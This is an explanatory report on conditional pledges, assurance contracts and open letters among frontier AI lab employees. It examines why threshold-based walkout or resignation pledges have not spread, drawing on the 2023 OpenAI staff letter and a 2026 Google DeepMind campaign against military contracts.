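# Why conditional pledges among AI lab employees have not been widely adopted

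## What is a conditional pledge, and what would it ask of AI lab employees?

A conditional pledge is a promise to make a sacrifice only if certain conditions are met, usually that enough other people make the same promise. Crowdfunding applies the principle to money. Several writers have proposed such pledges for employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). An employee would promise to stop work or resign if a set number of colleagues promised the same. Until then, nobody would have to do either.

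The case for such a pledge starts with the fact that some of the people who build AI systems worry about where the work is heading but keep doing it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests this may be partly because researchers feel powerless to change the direction on their own. Someone who leaves alone bears all the consequences of leaving, and the company can fill the post. Several hundred people stopping together might have more influence.

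Employees of these companies have signed open letters in large numbers. Nobody has publicly reported a conditional pledge with a comparable following.

### The parts of a pledge

Signers of the LessWrong proposal would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs signed the same statement. The proposal does not specify K or N.

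The proposed pledge would be open to employees of seven companies, the five above plus Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, and they should revoke the pledge if they leave the lab they signed from. Without such checks, the count would mean little because it could include journalists or former employees.

A signer promises to "walk away," which could mean taking vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, joining a walkout against company policy, or coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety work. The mildest of these uses up some vacation days, and the most drastic may lose the signer their job. (Other versions of the idea call for resignation.) Two people can therefore sign the same pledge with quite different sacrifices in mind, which matters if outsiders treat the number of signers as a measure of resolve.

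The participation threshold is the number or share of signers a pledge needs before it binds anyone. In this proposal each lab must reach the threshold separately, presumably so that one company's staff do not stop while a rival's carry on. Whether the pledge takes effect therefore depends on the least willing lab. The proposal's sample tally shows three organizations with 27, 98 and 125 signers. If the threshold were 100, only the third would have reached it, and nobody at any of the three would have to stop. A threshold can also count some groups separately. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives the example of a university letter that needs 500 signatures, 100 of them from tenured faculty. A lab pledge could likewise require a minimum number of the researchers who run the largest training jobs, whose absence the company would probably notice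 soonest.

Some pledges add a red line, an act or event that signers say in advance they will not accept from their employer, such as dropping a published safety commitment. The LessWrong proposal has no red line and would take effect as soon as enough people signed.

The organizer is the person or body that drafts a pledge and recruits signers. The custodian, which may be the organizer or a piece of software, verifies the signers and holds their names. Cashman, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, offers a sample workplace contract under which the letter and its signatures are published together only if at least 200 employees sign. Otherwise, the list is destroyed without being seen. He calls this guarantee "failure privacy": no signer's name is revealed if the threshold is never reached.

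Failure privacy protects signers' names but does not hide the attempt. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) uses a separate term, "attempt privacy", for the case in which outsiders see neither a count nor an announcement of failure. The LessWrong proposal would give signers failure privacy but not attempt privacy, because a website would display a running tally for each lab, with the labs' names masked. Its author wants the tallies partly as a public signal and partly so that signers can see when the pledge is close to taking effect and make plans, but management could see this too.

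### From refundable money to conduct

Conditional pledges are based on the assurance contract, an agreement that uses contributions only if the total promised reaches a set level. Cashman illustrates it with a filmmaker who needs $20,000 for a documentary. If each supporter gives $50, the filmmaker receives the money once 400 people have contributed. If only 399 have contributed by the deadline, they all get their money back.

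Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed contributions with a refund in 1989, and Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explained the logic with the example of a town facing a flood. The example involves labor, so it is closer to a walkout than crowdfunding is. The town needs a dike six feet high, and anything lower is useless. A resident who helps build a finished dike gains 900. One who works while the others stay home loses 100 in wasted effort, and one who stays home while the others finish the dike gains 950.

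People stay home for two reasons: they fear working for nothing (the loss of 100), and they are tempted to let their neighbors do the work (the extra 50). The mayor can address the fear by calling volunteers to the town hall and announcing that work will begin only if enough of them come. Volunteers then lose nothing if too few others turn up. The extra 50 for staying home remains. Tabarrok went on to design a "dominance" version that also pays volunteers a bonus if too few come. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that this version has worked in laboratory experiments.

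A pledge by lab staff differs from both examples because its failure can leave participants worse off. The film's backer is where she started once she gets her $50 back, but an employee whose name has come out is not, because, as Cashman points out, no refund can make an identified dissenter anonymous again. Failure privacy, which keeps the names secret if the pledge fails, therefore serves the same purpose as the refund in crowdfunding, and without it the pledge loses most of its point. In Cashman's formal model, if the custodian publishes failed lists as well as successful ones, a signer ends up in the same position as if she had spoken openly, except that she has also gone to the trouble of signing up. The closest ancestor of a pledge with private names is therefore the "information escrow" rather than a funding scheme. Cashman traces such pledges to this system, which Ian Ayres and Cait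 Unkovic described in 2012 and which stores allegations of wrongdoing and releases them only when set conditions for corroboration are met.

Success is also less secure for a pledge than for a fund. A fund that has reached $20,000 has that money, but a custodian with 200 pledges has only statements of intent, because nobody can hold a three-month work stoppage in escrow. Cashman similarly distinguishes publishing a jointly signed letter, which completes the act, from promising to attend a later strike, when people may still fail to appear.

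An organizer can allow for people backing out by setting the threshold higher than the number needed. Cashman calculates how many signatures a public letter needs if some signers may repudiate it as soon as it comes out. If safety requires ρ people to stand by the letter, and up to a fraction φ of the signers may repudiate it, the threshold has to be ρ/(1 − φ), assuming nobody is certain to stay. The same calculation seems to apply to a walkout. If 200 people have to stop work for it to be safe, and up to one in five of those who pledged might back out that morning, the organizer needs 250 names, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

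### What can set a pledge off

The trigger is the moment when all of a pledge's conditions are met and signers must act. The usual condition is that a set number of colleagues sign, but a pledge can have other conditions, which do not protect signers in the same way.

Requiring a minimum number of signatures protects each signer from acting alone. But this condition isn't tied to anything the company has done, so signers would have to stop on whatever day the last required signature arrived.

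A red line gives signers a reason to act that they can explain to other people, and it gives an employer who knows about the pledge a reason not to cross it. Someone then has to decide whether the company has crossed it. If the red line is the only condition, a signer may also find that she is the only one leaving.

The third possibility is to wait for a named leader: "I will resign if the head of research resigns." The leader goes first and takes the full risk before anybody else has to move. Cashman's model has a similar "vanguard" of people who take part whatever the rest do. In his analysis, a contract expands participation from an existing vanguard and cannot be relied on to start from nobody, so a committed leader may help a pledge considerably. But her departure guarantees her followers only one companion, not 200.

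An organizer can combine conditions, such as 200 signatures and the company crossing a red line. The pledge might reach 200 signatures two years before the company crosses the line, and in that time some signers leave, are promoted or change their minds. The organizer must also choose when to release the names. Releasing them at 200 signatures warns the company while it can still change course, but exposes every signer before anyone has stopped work. Waiting until the company crosses the line protects the signers but gives up much of the warning.

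### One lab and four ways to object

The table compares a pledge to stop work with more familiar ways of objecting at a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, where the pledge takes effect at 200 signatures. It assumes that everyone willing to take part does so and that a strike needs a simple majority of all employees.

| | 150 people are willing | 200 people are willing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Nobody stops work and no names come out | All 200 must stop work, and their names come out together |
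| Open letter | 150 signatures, no further obligation | 200 signatures, no further obligation |
| Lone resignation | One person leaves | One person leaves |
| Strike vote | The motion fails | The motion fails, 301 votes short |

An open letter in its simplest form publishes signatures as they arrive, so the first 20 signers are exposed before the next 20 decide, and recruitment can stall at what Cashman calls the exposure barrier. Real letters often reduce this exposure. In July 2026, staff at several labs signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and a copy of the list saved on July 28 shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The more important difference between a letter and a pledge is what a signature commits people to. According to the LessWrong proposal, willingness to sign a pledge is a stronger statement because it shows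 readiness to make a personal sacrifice. That is plausible when the threshold is within reach. With only 40 of 200 required signatures, signing a pledge carries about as little personal risk as signing a letter, and an observer would be right to discount it.

A lone resignation is the only act in the table that needs nobody else's cooperation, and nobody can doubt its sincerity. But it uses up the employee's bargaining power at once. If 150 people at the invented lab would stop work together and one of them resigns alone, the company doesn't learn about the other 149.

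A conditional pledge is most like a strike vote, since both settle on collective action before anyone acts. But a strike vote decides for the whole group. If 501 of 1,000 employees vote in favor, the union can call the 499 who voted no out on strike too. A pledge binds only its signers, so 200 of those employees could act together even if they would lose a vote. A strike vote also requires a body with the standing to hold one, which few AI researchers have. Google DeepMind staff sought to unionize in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported talk of employees abstaining from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Cashman suggests that union organizers could use a conditional list first, to assemble a named committee before any certification election without exposing workers if the committee stays too small.

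### Why the rarity needs explaining

An employee of the hypothetical lab might be willing to stop work alongside 199 others, but not alone. A letter would let her speak out without stopping work, and resigning would mean stopping alone. A conditional pledge suits her because she owes nothing until there are 200 signatures, and if that never happens, nobody learns that she signed. If fear of acting alone were the main thing holding lab staff back, pledges should be at least as common as letters.

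Many employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are evidently concerned about the pace of AI work. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that staff of all four companies had signed the July statement, which requested government tools for slowing AI if necessary. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the total above 1,200 and reported that the signatories included senior executives.

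There may have been more attempts at a conditional pledge than anyone outside the labs knows about, because a pledge that kept both its signers' names and its existence private, and then fell short, would leave no trace. But if a pledge had reached its threshold, somebody would have noticed a few hundred people stopping work at the same time.

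## What has been proposed, and what have employees signed instead?

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* sets out the most detailed plan for a conditional pledge at the frontier labs. It is still a draft, posted in May 2026 to ask for feedback, including whether researchers would find any version of the plan acceptable. Since June 2024, staff at several of these labs have signed at least four open letters about the risks of AI or its military use.

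### A survey, then a pledge

The May plan starts with a survey of staff at the seven labs. Respondents would read a draft of the pledge and say whether they would publicly sign some version of it and, if not, what stops them. The plan leaves the threshold and the length of the stoppage open, presumably because the answers would help set them. The organizers would build the website to collect pledges only if enough people accepted some version.

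The author took the idea partly from synthetic biology, where researchers agreed to halt work on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. The author accepts that the two fields differ in many ways. An especially important difference seems to be that a lab employee who stops work is withholding something her employer pays for, and the employer can give the work to someone else.

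The author expects some benefit even if nobody walks out. Besides the public signal from the tallies, the survey would show what holds researchers back, and a failed pledge might weaken the argument that governments can let the industry regulate itself. That last benefit is doubtful, because a company could cite a low count as evidence that few of its staff want to stop. The count alone would not show whether the others disagreed, feared losing a visa or had never heard of the pledge.

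The author foresaw many reasons employees might refuse. Signers might lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Foreign staff at US companies might lose their right to stay in the country, and researchers in China might attract government scrutiny. Others might think their own work is harmless, that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the dangers, or that a stoppage would achieve nothing.

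Before the survey can start, an organizer has to reach enough lab employees and confirm where they work without alerting their employers. The author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey would probably also need approval from an institutional review board (a committee that vets research on human subjects), and therefore a partner such as a university or think tank.

The author could not lead the project at the time and offered it to anyone who wanted it. No one has publicly taken it up, so most lab employees have probably never had the chance to sign or refuse this pledge.

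### A shared promise to resign

Another writer on LessWrong proposed a resignation contract in 2026. The argument starts with a researcher who joins a company because of its safety commitments and tells her new boss that she will quit if the company abandons them. A few months later, the company abandons them. Her resignation alone is unlikely to reverse the decision. If she stays and sets a new condition for quitting, her next warning will be less convincing.

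The writer first considered a union, but doubted that US labor law would let a union bargain over business strategy or admit researchers who lead teams. The writer has since become more hopeful about unions. The alternative was a contract in which employees agree to resign if their employer crosses stated red lines. Everyone would sign the same text, because an employer cannot easily take account of hundreds of slightly different vows. A third party would keep the signatures confidential and tell the employer how many people had signed.

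The third party might also decide whether the company had crossed a line, although the writer concedes that this may only pass the problem to someone else. Software could do part of the third party's job. One precedent is Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that alerts a lawyer only when more than a set number of people name the same person.

The writer did not draft any red lines and called drafting them the hard part. If a line is too mild, nobody will believe that well-paid staff would resign over it. If it is too extreme, then by the time the company crosses it, a mass resignation may be too late to help. A company that knows the exact wording can also look for ways to carry on without technically breaching it.

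Unlike the May pledge, the resignation contract has a red line but no participation threshold. Its author wants many people to sign so that the threat is credible, but each signer's promise holds no matter how many others sign. If only ten people signed and the company crossed the line, all ten would still have to resign.

Neither plan was ready to sign, since the May pledge still lacked its numbers and the resignation contract its red lines.

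Other suggestions are even less developed. *Unions for AI safety?*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility of workers coordinating slowdowns or strikes across companies and countries. In an online discussion of whether lab staff face a collective action problem, one commenter asked if anyone had considered a dominant assurance contract, Tabarrok's version with the bonus.

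### The letters that found signers

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on June 4, 2024, with 13 signatures. Eleven signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signers called on AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reproduces the full text.

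Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign under his own name. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company agreed on the need for rigorous debate, as Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*.

*We Will Not Be Divided* followed in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to agree to what Anthropic had refused. Staff at those two companies urged their leaders to refuse as well. The list grew quickly:

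- Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of February 26.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total above 450, about half of them anonymous.
- Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures on March 10.
- Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, later gave figures of nearly 1,000 people from Google and over 100 from OpenAI.

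The organizers' reason for the letter could also justify a conditional pledge. They wrote that the attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). An OpenAI researcher who read the list of signatures could see that hundreds of people at Google shared her view, but not whether any of them would stop work over it.

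On April 27, 2026, Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, urging him to refuse classified military AI work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of AI researchers had signed. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees objected that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on classified networks, which have no connection to the outside. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number of signers above 600. A week later, a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that it had reached around a thousand.

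By then Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Fortune reported. The signers had not promised in their letter to do anything if Pichai turned them down.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, became the largest of the four. On July 28, the day the statement came out, akrolsmir saved a copy of the list with 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters of the statement.

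These numbers are large for an open letter, but the signers are a small share of each company's staff. Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind; the blogger thezvi reproduces the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Thezvi notes that recruitment seems to have concentrated on prominent staff, so the percentages probably understate support among senior researchers.

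The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to build the pacing tools, but did not ask any company to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

thezvi credits the careful wording for much of this support. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers. People who disagreed about slowing down could therefore sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed and wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

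A pledge has to be more specific, because its signers need to know what they must do and when. Some of the letter's 1,324 signers would presumably refuse to stop work however many colleagues joined them, because they do not think the work should stop. The number of people who might sign a pledge is therefore smaller than the letter suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

### What the signers took on

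In each letter, employees asked somebody else to act.

| Letter | Whom they asked | What they wanted | Anonymous signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn | AI companies | Protection for staff who raise concerns about risks | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| We Will Not Be Divided | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refusal of the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons | About half of the first 450 |
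| Letter to Sundar Pichai | Google's chief executive | Refusal of classified military work | Unknown |
| Pacing the Frontier | US government | Support for tools to pace AI development | 267 of 1,134 (24%) |

None of the letters obliged signers to do anything further if their request was refused. Some Google and OpenAI employees went beyond a letter in March 2026 by filing a brief supporting Anthropic's court case against the government. But Fortune reported that they filed it in a personal capacity, and a court would decide what happened next.

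Signing a letter can still be risky. *A Right to Warn* says that some of its signers feared retaliation, and the high share of anonymous signatures suggests that others did too. The share was much lower for *Pacing the Frontier*, which two of the employers endorsed. This fits the idea that people hide their names mainly when management may object, although the letters differ in too many other ways to be sure. But someone who signs a letter knows that day what she has agreed to do, while someone who signs a conditional pledge might have to give up her salary months later, on a date that depends on other people.

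### What "not widely adopted" can mean

Outsiders might see no pledge for several reasons. Nobody may have launched one, which seems to be what happened to the May proposal. An organizer may have approached employees, most of whom said no. A pledge may be circulating privately, still short of its threshold, or an organizer may have tried, failed and destroyed the list. Outsiders might not see even a fully signed pledge if it also depends on a red line that the company has not yet crossed.

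A large private attempt is less likely to have gone unnoticed than a small one. To collect 200 signatures, an organizer would probably have to approach far more than 200 people, and lab employees talk to reporters. A group of friends who sounded out 20 colleagues and then gave up could easily have escaped notice. Those colleagues' reasons for refusing would be the best evidence on why pledges fail, but no one can even count such attempts.

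No conditional pledge with a large following among frontier lab staff had come to light by early December 2026, but this does not mean that employees considered one and turned it down.

Protest over AI grew that autumn, but in other forms. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, resigned from Anthropic without making his resignation depend on anyone else's. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

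Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on the general public to walk out on October 20, with partners that included the Women's March and National Nurses United. The protest went ahead on a fixed date instead of waiting for a minimum number of participants. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind's London office were preparing to vote on a union at the start of December.

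### Two tests for an explanation

An explanation for the lack of pledges must identify something that discourages people from pledging but discourages them much less, or not at all, from signing a letter. Indifference to the risks of AI doesn't explain the difference, because indifferent people would have had little reason to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. A general shortage of willing organizers is not enough either, because people drafted four letters, found the signers and, in at least one case, verified them. An explanation based on organizers would have to show why a pledge is harder to organize than a letter.

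An explanation also has to account for the times lab employees did threaten to leave together, most notably in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff did so after the board dismissed Sam Altman. That episode is evidence against the view that AI researchers will never risk their jobs together. The circumstances were arguably different, but the difference helps explain the lack of pledges only if it would matter to someone deciding whether to sign one.

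An explanation that passes one of these tests can easily fail the other. The more employees stand to lose by leaving, the easier it is to explain why they would sign a letter and not a pledge, but the harder it is to explain why so many people at OpenAI were ready to leave.

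## What happened when AI lab staff did threaten to leave together?

On November 20, 2023, almost everyone who worked at OpenAI signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The board had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, three days earlier, and the signers wanted the directors to reinstate him and resign. By the end of the next day the board had agreed to take him back, and none of the signers had to leave.

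A later attempt at Google DeepMind failed. In early 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist there, tried to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI without firm limits. He hoped one very senior colleague would threaten to resign, and he found a few others willing to back that colleague. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway, and some employees later resigned one by one.

Neither case involved a conditional pledge in the strict sense, because nobody's promise depended on a minimum number of signers. They are still the closest recorded examples of lab staff threatening to leave together.

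### Five days at OpenAI

- Friday, November 17: The board fired Altman and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned, and so did several senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- Saturday, November 18: Most employees publicly backed Altman and Brockman, many by posting a heart online.
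- Sunday, November 19: Altman returned to the office for talks, but the board turned him down and chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them.
- Monday, November 20: The letter became public. It had nearly 500 signatures when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the text. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).
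- Tuesday, November 21: Late that night the board agreed to Altman's return.

The signers, 97% of the staff, first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. Two sentences later, they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. They set no date, and someone who wanted to stay could have pointed to the words "may choose to resign."

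The signers set no participation threshold either, so an early signer could in theory have had to leave with only a few colleagues, as with the resignation contract. In practice, early signers had little reason to worry, because Microsoft's offer covered everyone and the list of signatures was growing fast.

The board never fully met the terms. The signers had asked all four directors to leave, but only three did, and Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Apparently no signer resigned over it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether signers do what they promised once a pledge takes effect.

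### What made the letter easy to sign

Leaving looked unusually safe that Monday because offers from Microsoft and Salesforce at least partly addressed the fears about jobs, pay and visas that might keep someone from signing a pledge. Microsoft had assured the signers that it had a position for every OpenAI employee. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the legal work for a new subsidiary had taken less than 24 hours and that Microsoft had put the possible cost of the hiring at nearly $25 billion. Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, extended the offer to staff on US visas.

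Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were partway through selling some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the sale almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. Signing a conditional pledge normally puts employees' shares at risk, but these shares were already at risk, and signing was a way to protect their value. Actually leaving for Microsoft, however, would probably have destroyed much of that value.

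Some employees later described the threat as a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that one former employee told Business Insider it was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another source in the same report thought Altman was not the best chief executive but said millions of dollars were at stake. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of that report, adds that some staff doubted Microsoft would honor its verbal promise to match their pay. These are anonymous recollections gathered by one outlet, so they don't show how many signers felt the same way.

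Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted as a director to fire Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return. He gave a different reason for signing, testifying that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026).

### Who circulated it, and who felt pressed to sign

It isn't clear who wrote the letter. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports from trial evidence that Murati signed first. Before the letter went to the board, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. She replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She later called the letter "our petition" in a message to a Microsoft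 executive.

There was also plenty of enthusiasm among lower-ranking staff. *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* relays Brockman's account that the rush to sign briefly crashed Google Docs. Staff had also canceled Thanksgiving plans and met in backyards to organize.

An employee who opposes her company usually has to worry about retaliation from her managers, but here the managers had signed too. The board could have retaliated only by dismissing nearly the whole company.

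Refusing to sign was arguably riskier than signing. With 747 names on the list, colleagues could easily have worked out who the other 23 were. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared holding out to joining a short public list of people who don't like the boss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, agreed that the board should resign but objected to details of the letter and did not sign. According to thezvi's post *OpenAI #8*, he has described being pressured to sign. The same post raises the possibility that many of those who refused were gone six months later, either because they disliked the company's direction or because colleagues had frozen them out.

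Two of the directors who fired Altman have described a similar atmosphere. Tasha McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Helen Toner told the podcast Clearer Thinking that quite a lot of people had bad things to say about Altman but were afraid of what might happen to them. Both directors were on the losing side, so their accounts need some caution. But if they are even partly right, fear of retaliation pushed OpenAI employees toward signing, and the 97% figure overstates how many wanted to follow Altman out.

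On Monday night the directors were still willing to test whether employees would actually leave, according to The Irish Times. They gave way a day later. Fortune (2023) attributed the reversal to the threat of a brain drain and to Microsoft's blanket job guarantee, which made the threat believable. Investors were also exploring legal action, so the letter was not the only pressure on the board.

The 2023 OpenAI episode is a weak test of the six explanations because almost everything that might stop an employee from signing a pledge was missing at the same time. Employees had jobs waiting and a financial reason to sign, their managers supported them, and everyone could see what the demand was. Any of the six explanations could be right about pledges and still be consistent with what happened.

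### One scientist instead of 100 engineers

Staff at Google DeepMind opposed something their top management wanted. Turner's campaign began in January 2026 as an objection to Google's cloud business with US immigration authorities. It widened in February, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept contracts for all lawful uses.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay he published in July after resigning, Turner says he considered a mass resignation and rejected it. He thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought ten such people might be enough, then decided he might need only Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project.

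Turner also thought that a large coalition would be easy to break. If several senior people told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that they would leave, he could offer the most senior of them $15 million to stay. Once a few had accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed, and they would stay too. A participation threshold does not remove this problem, because a company can offer the bonuses after the threshold is met.

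Turner wanted Dean to feel supported. On February 26 he posted a message in an internal discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. The signers did not offer to leave if he failed.

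The second form of support was smaller and more secret. Turner writes that several senior employees signaled that if Dean took a firm stand with Pichai, they would too. This is close to a pledge to follow a named leader, but Turner is the only source for it. He doesn't name the employees or say how many there were, and it isn't clear whether they were ready to resign or only to object.

Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17. He brought 25 pages of proposed contract limits and suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner won't describe the rest of the conversation, so outsiders do not know whether he asked Dean to threaten to resign or what Dean replied. Turner infers that Dean never made such a threat, because the final contract contained no binding limits, but he acknowledges that this is a guess. Dean may have threatened to leave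 and failed to persuade Pichai.

Dean has publicly shown more sympathy for Turner's cause than that guess suggests. A week before the lunch, he signed the legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and Turner credits him as the only Google executive to act publicly.

On April 1 Turner sent his proposal to Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner says they never did. In late April, as more than 600 employees were asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, Google signed a contract for it. According to press reports Turner quotes, the parties agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He considers the wording unenforceable because Google got no right to veto lawful government decisions.

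Turner says readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. The New York Times reported on the petition, and the brief and the April letter are public. Turner's account is the only public source for the senior employees' support, the lunch, and the exchanges with Hassabis and his policy staff.

Turner never asked the 250 petition signers to threaten to leave, because he had already decided that their leaving would not matter. The case therefore does not show that employees will sign a petition but not threaten to leave. Turner's doubt about impact ruled out a mass pledge before any of the signers had to think about money or retaliation.

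### The poll that never took place

Turner also looked for pressure from outside Google. On February 25, two days before Anthropic's deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms, he was in Paris for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, for a public statement, and says Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. He then asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who chairs IASEAI's steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner says Russell agreed and promised a vote of the members.

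In remarks that Turner recorded at the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said that a company should be free to refuse a use of its product without facing economic destruction. He thought it was up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand. He also thought IASEAI would try to hold an online poll if there was time. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, told the audience more definitely that IASEAI would ask its members' opinions.

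According to Turner, Nitzberg also texted him the rules. If two-thirds of the members agreed, Russell would sign a statement for the association. Otherwise he would sign a personal one that others could join. Turner paid the $75 membership fee so that he could vote.

The poll never opened, and Turner writes that no statement followed from Russell or the association. He says Nitzberg gave him several reasons, including a lack of time and, later, that Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner accepts that the deadline was tight but points out that Google did not sign for another two months. Russell's public remarks were more hedged than the promise Turner remembers, so the two men may have understood their conversation differently.

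The planned vote would have worked somewhat like a pledge with a threshold, since the association would take a position only if enough members agreed. Members would have risked far less than with a pledge, because nobody's job depended on the result. Even so, they could not find out whether they had a two-thirds majority unless a few officers opened the vote.

### What did the 2018 pledge require?

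Turner believed that Dean had, in effect, already promised to leave. In 2018 Dean signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit, announced the pledge that July with signatures from 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organizations, including Hassabis and Google DeepMind. The count has since reached 5,218.

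This was a promise about conduct, and it bound each signer no matter how many others signed. But the signers did not mention their employers or resignation, and did not name anyone to decide whether someone had broken the promise.

Turner argues that anyone who stays at Google and keeps improving its best models is supporting the development of autonomous weapons, because Google sells those models to a military that wants such weapons, and it has given up the right to restrict how the military uses them. He thinks the honest options for a signer in that position are to explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, to admit to no longer holding it, or to quit.

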